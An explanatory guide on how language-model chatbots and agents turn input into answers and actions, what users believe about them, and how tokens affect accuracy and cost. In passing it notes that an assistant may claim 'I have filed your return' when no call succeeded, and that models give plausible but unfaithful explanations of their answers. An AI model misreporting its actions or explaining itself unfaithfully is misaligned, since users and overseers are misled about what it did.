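# Explaining to users how language models read input, produce answers and take actions

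## From a user's message to an answer or an action

A chatbot is a product that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that assigns probabilities to what comes next and uses them to produce text piece by piece. Companies also use LLMs to build agents, which are systems in which a model chooses actions, carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an order database, reads the results and continues. Users see their message and the answer or action that follows. Designers, help-page writers, teachers and auditors have to explain what happens in between, or judge other people's explanations. An explanation can fail because it describes a process that does not occur, or because it is true but does not help users tell a good answer from a bad one.

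Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "How long do I have to return the boots I bought?", reads the reply, and then writes, "File the return for me." *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a minimal working model of such an assistant. The stages below follow its order, with written reasoning and tool use placed where they occur in current assistants.

### The stages

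The software first assembles the context, which is everything the model gets for this reply. The customer's question is a small part of it. The system prompt comes before the question and contains the provider's standing instructions, which the customer usually doesn't see. The software may also add earlier messages, descriptions of the available tools and, in this case, a passage from the shop's returns policy retrieved by a search.

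It then splits all this text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.

The model uses the whole sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. If the reply so far is "You have" and the policy passage gives 30 days, "30" will probably get a high probability, "14" a much lower one and "purple" almost none.

The software then picks one token. Depending on its settings, it either always takes the most probable token or samples, choosing at random according to the probabilities. Sampling is why the same question can get differently worded answers and occasionally a different answer. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the model produces a token that ends the reply.

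Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. They produce this reasoning through the same loop as the answer. *Thinking*, a page for developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as generated content like the answer, in a separate block. For the boots, the reasoning might compare the delivery date with the 30 days. The model then uses that text to produce the answer.

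In the second message, the user asks for something that text alone cannot do. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It generates a structured request, such as the name of a returns tool with the order number filled in. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer context and may generate another request or a closing message. The closing message is also generated text, and a statement in it such as "I have filed your return" is true only if the software made the call and the call succeeded.

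Some companies add filters, which are separate programs that check text going into or out of the model and can block or replace it. Lin gives the example of the official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, where filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

In the last stage, the software displays the text, along with any links, buttons and progress notes the designers chose. Display can begin before the other stages finish. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, and add further findings afterwards. In an assistant built that way, the customer could be reading "You have 30 days" before the software has looked up the order.

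### The model and the system around it

The model's only part in this sequence is to take in tokens and return probabilities. Everything else (the instructions, the search, the returns tool, the filters, the screen) belongs to the system, the product a company has built around the model. Two shops could therefore use the same model and have assistants that behave quite differently.

Lin reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, by between 32.6% and 49.0% on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, compared with GPT-4 alone. So a help page that reads "the assistant only knows what it learned in training" may be accurate about the model but false about the product the user is using. People also make the opposite mistake of crediting the model with abilities that a search tool supplies.

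People also tend to assign responsibility to the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot could be separately responsible for the misinformation it gave, and held the airline liable.

### Where the information sits

When the assistant produces "30 days", the number could have come from any of three places. Lin argues that much of the confusion about what chatbots remember comes from failing to distinguish between them.

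The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model. They hold a compressed, incomplete trace of the training text, which is enough for the model to produce the fact that many shops allow about a month. They do not change while people use the product. The context holds the text supplied for this reply, such as the policy passage and the conversation so far, and the model can use that text only while it remains there. The company keeps separate stores of order records, policy pages, user profiles and logs. Nothing in these stores affects a reply until the software copies it into the context.

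If the search doesn't return the policy passage, the model can still write "You have 30 days" from its weights, and that answer looks the same to the user as one based on the policy.

How to correct an error also depends on where the information is held. A customer who replies "but I bought them in the sale" changes the context of that conversation only, which doesn't help the next customer. If the shop edits its policy page, the change can affect every later reply for which the assistant fetches the page. The weights change only when a company trains the model again. Companies may use chat logs for this training, so "the assistant learns from my chats" can be partly true of a later model even if it is false of today's conversation.

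### What users can see

Users reliably see only their own message and the final display. Their view of the rest of the sequence is incomplete and varies by company.

Part of the context Claude reads in Anthropic's apps is a set of core instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of them, used in some chats with web search turned off. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction he could not find there. Claude replied that the software adds further blocks for memory, web search, citations and file creation, depending on which features are on. Willison had already noticed in April that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of tools. Claude's list is weaker evidence than a company document because it is a model's account of its own context, but Anthropic also presents the published text as only one version.

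Personal information in the context is somewhat easier to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a list headed "Sources" may appear under a reply that drew on past chats, saved memories, files or connected email. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

Chat screens normally show users only the finished text, not the tokens, probabilities, sampling or alternatives behind it. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can at least get token counts. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model generated were reasoning, so about 86% of its output was text that nobody outside OpenAI could read.

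OpenAI does not release raw reasoning to developers, though they can ask for a summary. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw text either. A different model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and many Claude models return no reasoning text by default. An app built on these interfaces that displays the model's "thinking" is therefore displaying a summary of its reasoning.

Tool use is the most visible of the middle stages, at least in some products. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's GPT-6 Pro has been able to split a job among several agents. According to OpenAI, the conversation shows each agent's progress, and a user can open a finished task to check the work. Filters are the least visible stage. A user may notice a refusal or a reply that vanishes halfway, but training can also make a model refuse, and Lin points out that when a model's weights are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether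 a refusal came from a filter or from training.

### Four kinds of transparency

A company cannot usefully show people everything, so it has to choose what to tell them. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023, published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024), Liao and Vaughan start from the person who needs to know. They take transparency to mean enabling people to form an appropriate understanding of what a model or system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control its output. A developer choosing a model needs different information from a novelist who uses one for editing, or from a public figure worried about how an AI search engine describes them. An approach succeeds if it helps such a person reach their goal. One goal is to have the right level of trust, which sometimes means less trust. The human-centred division used here comes from this paper.

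Liao and Vaughan's four approaches are documenting the model, publishing evaluation results, explaining outputs and communicating uncertainty. This list needs some adjustment. For someone using a finished assistant, documentation and evaluation results can count as one approach, since both describe the system in general and serve much the same purpose. Links to search results, which Liao and Vaughan treat as a form of explanation, should be a separate approach because people respond to them differently. The adjusted list is telling people about the system in general, explaining one output, stating uncertainty and showing sources.

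The shop might explain on a help page that its assistant reads the returns policy, can file returns and sometimes makes mistakes. This general information can be true without helping the customer judge the particular reply about the boots.

An explanation of one output answers "why 30 days?". It might read: "Your boots were full price, and full-price items have a 30-day limit."

A statement of uncertainty is useful to the customer only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often such answers are right. The model's internal probabilities are a poor substitute because they are split among phrasings that mean nearly the same thing, such as "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month". A low probability for one phrasing can therefore reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

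A source, here a link to the policy page, lets the customer check the answer without relying on the assistant, if the page supports the sentence that cites it. Liao and Vaughan cite a study which found that AI search engines often made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations.

People easily misread links and a confident tone in a model's answer. A link shows where a customer can check a claim, but it doesn't establish that the model got the claim from there. A confident tone doesn't show how confident the model is, either.

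### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) used this distinction to examine self-explanations, the reasons a model gives for its answers. It warned that demand for user-friendly interfaces was favouring plausibility and might be reducing faithfulness.

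Liao and Vaughan reproduce an example from early tests of GPT-4. A tester asked for "The doctor is here" in Portuguese and got the masculine form, "O médico está aqui". When the tester asked why, the model replied, plausibly, that the English sentence leaves the gender open and that the default in Portuguese is usually masculine. The tester then asked which professions have a feminine default, and the model's list included "teacher". Yet in a new session, the model translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine "O professor" and explained that the default is usually masculine.

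Most readers who saw only one of these explanations would accept it. But if the model had been picking default forms, and its default for "teacher" was feminine, it should have written "A professora", so the stated rule does not explain what it wrote. Presumably something else influenced the choice, perhaps patterns in the training text, which neither explanation mentions. A contradiction like this is a good reason to doubt an explanation, but it is poor evidence of the real cause because replies can vary between sessions through sampling alone.

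*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. The model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. The paper also distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful from whether the answer is correct. For example, an assistant whose search had failed might reply, "30 days; I found no policy for this shop, so this is the period most shops use." The number could be wrong even though the explanation is faithful, and the customer would know to check. The danger is a wrong answer with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, because people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is incorrect.

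### The two acceptance rates

Researchers can measure persuasion of that sort by tracking how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation that informs users should raise acceptance of correct answers and lower acceptance of wrong ones, while one that only persuades will raise both.

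Studies differ on what counts as accepting a system's answer. The simplest measure is whether the user's final answer matches the system's, which includes people who would have given that answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) is stricter and counts only cases in which a person's initial decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Where a dataset has no initial decisions, the paper estimates the change from a control group that worked without AI.

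In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used the simple measure. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with replies from an invented assistant called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

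| What the reply contained | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors tended to match what participants already believed. Comparing the rows is more informative. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Adding sources without an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is the main reason for treating sources as a separate kind of transparency.

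Raising both rates can be worthwhile, depending on how often the system is right. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct and the rates in the table still hold, users would accept about 638 correct answers and 39 wrong ones when shown the answer alone. With an explanation, they would accept about 743 correct and 41 wrong. The rates might differ for easier questions or a better assistant. Accepting about a hundred more correct answers is probably worth two more mistakes when the question is about a pair of boots, but it may not be when a single wrong answer can do serious harm.

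## Finding out what users believe and choosing what to tell them

People who use a chatbot already have some idea of how it works, which researchers call a mental model, and they act on it even if no one has explained the product to them. A wrong mental model can do real damage. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example from programming. Programmers often keep passwords and other sensitive data in files that they list in .gitignore, a list of files for the version-control program Git to leave out of its records. A programmer who believes that this also keeps a coding agent from reading those files may let the agent send them to an outside company. A sentence about which files the agent reads might help that programmer, but a page about tokens and probabilities would not.

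### What polls have found

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about how chatbots work. They weighted the results to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?*

| What a chatbot does when someone asks it a question | Share of adults |
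|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction, so using chatbots does not seem to teach people how chatbots produce answers. The public knew somewhat more about training. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% said that it reads huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users answered that question correctly more often.

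Some of the 45% are partly right. The shop's assistant does look up the returns policy, if its search works, and then generates a sentence from it. None of the four options combines looking up with generating. Mishra argues, plausibly, that people who believe in a lookup are likely to trust the answers too much, but gives no figures on whether they do. Interviews in *Chatbots for News* (2026), by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, offer indirect support. Few users had deep knowledge of how chatbots work, yet users generally trusted them.

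Some poll questions test vocabulary more than understanding. In the 2025 poll, 51% knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. Some people who didn't know the word may still know that AI can make things up, although Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, could say what "LLM" stands for. A help page should therefore say "the assistant can make things up" instead of using "hallucinate".

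Other polls measure familiarity. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents in February 2026 had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. Chatbots were the first kind of AI that came to mind for 29%, and search engines for 3%. Neither result shows how people think a chatbot arrives at an answer.

Polls are also about chatbots in general. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that some researchers test how people understand one particular system, while others bring out lay theories about a whole class of systems. The shop can get lay theories about chatbots from a national poll, but it has to test for itself how people understand its own system.

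### What people say while they use a chatbot

People can answer a poll question correctly and still have a wrong idea of how the system works. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 regular users and had them think aloud during four search tasks. One participant had heard that the system calculates the probability of the next word, so a poll would probably have counted this person among the 28%. But the same participant then described a search in which the system "finds some corresponding resources in this database" and assembles a response.

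Eleven of the 16 participants could not say clearly how the data, the model and their question combined to produce a reply. Most of them worked in or studied design or computer science, and they rated their own technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Participants liked and opened the source links, but most did not conclude from them that the assistant had searched the web. Some had come across chatbots that made up links or added them after writing the answer.

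Users who talk about search are not always confused, though. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (Sousa, 2025) summarizes a study of 24 employees at a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to find information. Seventeen talked about search, which was reasonable because the chatbot was for finding information. Only nine mentioned concepts such as language models. More worryingly, many of the employees judged the answers by simple signs such as length instead of the credibility of the sources, and they were highly confident in wrong answers.

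Experience affects how people interpret a reply that makes no sense. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, interviewed 20 people who had received nonsensical replies from ChatGPT 3.5. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models thought the replies were errors, while novices thought the model was doing something of its own accord. Participants described how ChatGPT could change from a polite helper into an alien, or into a human-like being that might be hostile. Current assistants probably produce less outright nonsense than ChatGPT 3.5 did, but users could well interpret an agent's unexpected action in the same two ways. Users who think it is an error will try again or report it, while those who think the agent acted on purpose may argue with it or stop using the product.

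Drawings can reveal beliefs that people find hard to put into words. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through a hotel booking with two chatbots and then draw where their data went. ChatGPT used an extension from the travel company Expedia, while Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service. Participants had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, even though it involved a second company.

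Samples of 16 to 24 people can show that a belief exists but not how common it is. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which compares methods for studying mental models, interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Someone who has never wondered how a chatbot works may also make up a theory when asked.

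### Predictions and real questions

A prediction task comes closer to measuring the beliefs people act on. The researcher describes a case and asks what the system will do. For the shop, one case might be: "The returns policy page is offline. A customer asks how long they have to return boots. What does the assistant reply?" Someone who thinks of the assistant as a database will probably expect an error message, while someone who knows that the model can make up a plausible return period without seeing the policy will expect that it may still give a number of days.

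*Metrics for Explainable AI* advises researchers to ask for a confidence rating and a free-form explanation with each prediction, since the prediction alone gives only a glimpse of what someone thinks. The method misses any situation the researcher didn't think to include. With a language model, the researcher also has to run each case several times to find the right prediction, because sampling can change the reply.

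Different methods of finding out what users believe can give conflicting results. *Metrics for Explainable AI* cites an older study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method, and gives 10 to 12 representative participants as a reasonable number, which a small team can manage.

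Users' real questions show how they behave when no researcher is watching. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 10,536 messages, dating from December 2022 to January 2024, from conversations that 36 undergraduates donated. They argue that laboratory prompts and one-off surveys miss what students do when a reply is confusing or wrong. A writer working for the shop could search its logs, with customers' permission, for questions that reveal a belief, such as "Why did you forget what I told you yesterday?"

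Logs don't record why people act as they do. In the student data, an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of increased use the following week. Ammari and colleagues attribute this to the reward of seeing a failed exchange repaired. The messages cannot show whether students also took the apology as a sign that the new answer was correct.

Logs also contain little about errors that nobody noticed. The people interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* tended to check an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. Degachi and colleagues also saw participants grow suspicious of correct answers that surprised them. So users are least likely to complain about a wrong answer that fits what they already think.

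### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin lists six misconceptions that interviewers and pollsters can ask about. Each is partly true but goes too far. Lin's examples of the resulting mistakes mostly concern people who evaluate, build or regulate AI systems, so the last column here gives comparable mistakes that users and their managers could make.

| Misconception | What is true | What is wrong | A bad decision it can lead to |
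|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Developers first train the model to predict the next token | This describes the training, not a finished product with tools | A manager gives an agent access to orders without checks, thinking it only produces text |
| "It's the average of the internet" | The model learns from a vast body of text which continuations are likely | Any one reply depends on the instructions and settings, and others would give a different reply | A user gives up after a bland first draft |
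| "It just copies its training data" | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources | A student checks an essay only for copied sentences and misses a borrowed argument |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | The weights stay fixed during use, the context is limited, and a product may keep separate stores | Both versions treat three kinds of storage as one | A user expects a correction to last, or types in a secret because "it forgets" |
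| "Its safety training is a filter over a neutral core" | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the earlier model was not neutral either | A user coaxes out an "unfiltered" reply and takes it for the honest one |
| "It thinks like a person", or "it understands nothing" | Models perform many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill doesn't prove that there is a person inside, and the lack of one doesn't prove a lack of skill | A user takes an apology for a promise, or ignores a correct warning |

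Calling a language model "just autocomplete" misleads users as much as saying "it thinks like a person", even though it sounds like the expert view. Both slogans encourage people to predict what a product will do from a claim about what the model is. Lin's counterexample to "just autocomplete" is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each step was still next-token prediction, but anyone who reasoned from "autocomplete" would have badly underestimated the system.

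This complicates any effort to move people from the 45% in the 2025 poll to the 28% who correctly answered that a chatbot guesses which words come next. That answer becomes the first misconception if people take it as a complete explanation. A customer who learns only that may conclude that the shop's assistant cannot file a return.

Users can also make the opposite mistake about safety training and think that a model's trained behaviour is permanent. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 are public, and Lin describes how outside groups trained it further or edited the weights so that it refused fewer political questions but largely kept its other abilities. On the sixth misconception, Lin holds that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness. Philosophers still dispute such claims, but a help page can avoid the dispute by stating which tasks the assistant does reliably.

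Lin's paper supports its taxonomy with argument and has no data of its own. It cites studies in which some of these confusions appear, but it does not measure how common any of the six is or how often it leads to a bad decision. It also omits the belief that a person writes the replies, which 6% of Americans held in 2025. The list works best as a source of questions to ask a product's own users.

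### Choosing what to tell

No user needs all of this. A writer can start with what users have to decide and keep only the facts that would change a decision.

1. List the decisions. With most assistants, users decide whether to check a claim, ask again, start a new chat, withhold private data or approve an action. Users should help to draw up the list, because a company has little reason to add "whether to use the assistant at all".
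2. Find out what users do now, and which belief leads them to do it. If they already choose well, leave the matter alone. Some of Degachi and colleagues' participants started a new chat when the assistant got stuck, although few listed the conversation history as a part of the system.
3. For each poor choice, find the fact that would change it, and confirm with the developers that it is true of this product. A useful test is to complete the sentence "A user who knew this would now...". If the writer can't finish it, the fact can go.
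4. Consider changing the product instead. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that a dialogue system succeeded more often when its developers adapted its behaviour to what users already believed, even without telling them. If the shop's assistant replied "I can't find the policy" whenever its search failed, customers who expect an error message would be right, and the help page would need one warning fewer.
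5. Put each remaining fact where the decision comes up. In the study that Sousa summarizes, 16 of the 24 employees wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of the 16 opened the details on offer.

A longer page can serve people who are simply curious. The law may also require statements that change nobody's decision. A separate test is needed to find out whether users who read the chosen facts believe them and act on them.

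### A student

Suppose a history student preparing an essay asks a general chatbot for books on her topic and thinks it looks them up. She would act differently if she knew that it can produce a convincing reference to a book that does not exist. Lawyers have been misled in the same way. Lin mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case that exposed fabricated citations generated by AI. The student's help page could read: "The assistant can invent books and quotations. Find each one in the library catalogue before you cite it." The page doesn't need to explain next-token prediction, but it should tell her to check claims she agrees with too, since people tend to accept those without checking.

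When a user objects to an answer, the chatbot may apologize and give another. The user needs to know that the chatbot generates the apology the same way it generates its answers, and that the second answer needs checking as much as the first. If a wrong date keeps coming back, a help page can tell the user to start a new chat, because the old conversation still contains that date.

Private data matters little for a published topic, but if she pasted in an interview with her grandmother, the page could say whether the company keeps the text and how to delete it. Her chatbot takes no actions, so the page shouldn't cover approving them. It can also leave out tokens and safety training.

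### A clinic receptionist

A receptionist uses an AI assistant that reads the clinic's calendar and patient instructions, drafts replies and moves appointments once he approves. A patient asks whether to eat before a blood test, and the assistant drafts "Nothing for eight hours." As with the shop's 30 days, the receptionist can't tell from the wording whether the number comes from the clinic's instruction sheet. He needs a rule he can apply at the desk: "If the draft has no link to a clinic sheet, ask a nurse before you send it." The clinic could do better by having the software block medical instructions that lack such a link.

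Deciding when to start a new chat matters more for him than for the student. If he handles two patients in one conversation, the first patient's details are still in the context when the assistant drafts a reply to the second. He could learn to start a new chat for every patient, but he wouldn't need to if the software opened one whenever he opened a new record.

Someone using the clinic's system can't be expected to tell from the screen who receives what he types. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who booked hotels were less worried by the arrangement that involved an extra company. The notice should name every company that receives the text and say which details he must leave out. The clinic has to settle both points with its supplier before anyone writes the notice.

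The receptionist most needs a precise statement when he is deciding whether to approve an action. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) identifies five barriers that novices face with commercial agents, including having to work out what the agent can do and finding that agents operate as if users trust them completely. The text next to the approval button should state what pressing it will do: "This cancels Tuesday 10:00 immediately and books Thursday 14:00. Another patient may take the Tuesday slot." A general note that AI can make mistakes would not tell him that the old slot may be gone.

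The student loses almost nothing by asking again, but someone booking patients who repeats a request can book the same patient twice. If the assistant stalls after he approves a booking, the first request may already have gone through, so his instructions should tell him to check the calendar before repeating it.

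## Explaining what the system reads: tokens, context and memory

The student and the receptionist didn't need to hear about tokens. A developer who pays for tokens needs to know about them, and so does a teacher whose class asks why a chatbot that solves equations miscounts the r's in "cranberry". Many more people need to know what is in the context, because it affects whether they should repeat something, start a new chat or keep a detail to themselves.

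### How a tokenizer gets its pieces

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. Its developers choose the list of possible tokens before they train the model, usually by running an algorithm over a large body of text. One common algorithm is byte-pair encoding, which was originally a data-compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation models of the time typically used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and had trouble with any word outside it.

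The example in their code is small enough to work through on a whiteboard. The text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The algorithm starts from single letters, counts every pair of neighbours, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and then counts again.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 (6 in "newest", 3 in "widest") | es |
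| 2 | es + t | 9 (the same two words) | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 (5 in "low", 2 in "lower") | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 (the same two words) | low |

At the start, s + t also occurs nine times, and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it found first. Each merge changes the later counts. The pair w + e drops from eight occurrences to two after the first merge, because the second "e" in "newest" is now part of "es".

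To split a new word, the software applies the same merges in the same order. The word "lowest" is not in the text. It starts as l, o, w, e, s, t, and the four merges turn it into low + est. (The original code also adds a marker to the end of every word. Anyone who runs it will see "est" join with that marker before "lo" appears.)

Real tokenizers have far longer lists, often of more than 100,000 tokens. Capitals and spaces can also change the token, so according to OpenAI, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all be different tokens.

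The whiteboard example is misleading in one way, because "low" and "est" happen to be meaningful parts of the word. The algorithm only counts and ignores meaning, so a real tokenizer can split "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

### Letters and digits

The model receives each token as a number. The number for "est" does not contain the letters e, s and t, so the model has to learn that token's spelling during training. To count the letters in a word, it has to get the spelling of each token right and then add up the letters correctly.

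*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight fairly small open models could count the characters in words. Without written reasoning, the models were right on 43 of 44 one-token English words (97.7%), but on only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this drop doesn't prove that tokens are the cause, but a comparison with random strings of the same length gives better evidence. Tokenizers split random strings more finely, at about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English words, which makes individual letters more accessible to the model. Across all the tasks, accuracy on English and random text differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the models did better on random text in 23 of those. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, they should have done worse on it.

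Tokenization does not fully explain counting errors, though. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan had more than a hundred model variants count repeated symbols, as in "a, a, a". They designed the task so that tokenization would not affect the result. Every model counted correctly up to some length and then abruptly gave wrong answers, often round numbers such as 500.

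Current models make fewer of these mistakes. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", but the technology news site TechRadar (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 then found two r's in "cranberry", which has three. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) described how Google's AI search summaries kept suggesting that there are P's in "Google".

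How much the model reasons before answering now makes a large difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models without tools on tasks that most people find easy. One category covers simple mathematics and symbol handling, such as reversing or sorting strings. In this category, GPT-6.2 Astra's calculated chance of getting 16 attempts in a row right, four on each of four versions of a task, was 98.3% at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its lowest. Both figures probably understate everyday reliability, because the exam includes only tasks that some earlier model had failed. The paper also doesn't report letter counting separately. People make mistakes on such tasks too. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four human testers added or left out a letter.

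Numbers cause a related problem. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Commas would group it from the right, as 1,000,000. The token "123" therefore stands for 1,230 in 1234 and for 123,000 in 123456. A model that adds two long numbers has to determine each token's place value before it can line the tokens up. Some model families avoid this by giving every digit its own token.

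In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models from 2025 add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5, whose tokenizer also groups digits in threes, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. In many of its errors, one number was shifted relative to the other, so the wrong digits were added together. Other errors were wrong carries, which seemed random and had no clear link to tokens. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, most of its errors disappeared. The rest occurred when it didn't run the code or copied the result wrongly.

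A help page can turn this into one instruction: "For exact counts and sums, ask the assistant to run code, and check that it did."

### The same text in other languages

Developers train tokenizers mostly on English, so text in other languages tends to break into more pieces. Petrov and colleagues named this difference the tokenization premium in 2023 and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) repeated the measurement on current tokenizers, using 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations.

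| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| Arabic | 1.30 (Mistral) | 1.73 (Llama 3) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

A premium of 1.31 means that a language needs 31% more tokens than English. The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. For Hindi and Khmer, the count depends heavily on the model. Serval has built a French tokenizer and so has a stake in the subject, but it checked the counts for the open tokenizers against official or publicly mirrored versions.

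If the price per token is the same, a text that costs 100 euros to process in English costs 131 to 158 euros in French. A context window of 128,000 tokens also holds less in French, only as much as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens would hold in English. For Khmer with Mistral's tokenizer, the equivalent is about 8,900 English tokens.

Price steps can widen the cost gap between languages. Google charges twice as much per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a request passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a growing conversation, the French version reached that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

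Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies. Claude's current tokenizer split the English sentences into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced about 52,000 to 54,000. A customer should compare what each company charges to process the same document.

OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, found the rule too simple even for English, since words picked at random from a dictionary averaged only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token. A company that translates its help page into Hindi should replace the rule with a figure measured for Hindi on its own model.

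### Paying by the token

Developers usually pay for each token. Subscribers may never be billed per token, but tokens can still determine when they reach a usage limit. Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide*, a university help page, says that ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools measure usage in tokens, and that uploaded files count too.

Companies charge for both the text sent to the model and the text it produces. In an example from OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a user who sends a message of 10 tokens and receives a reply of 20 is billed for 30. In a chat, the software commonly resends the whole conversation with every new message. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth request contains 10,000, and the ten requests together contain 55,000. Companies may charge a different rate for the repeated part.

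The reasoning counts as output even when the user can't read it. In OpenAI's earlier example, the developer pays for all 1,186 tokens but can read only 162 of them.

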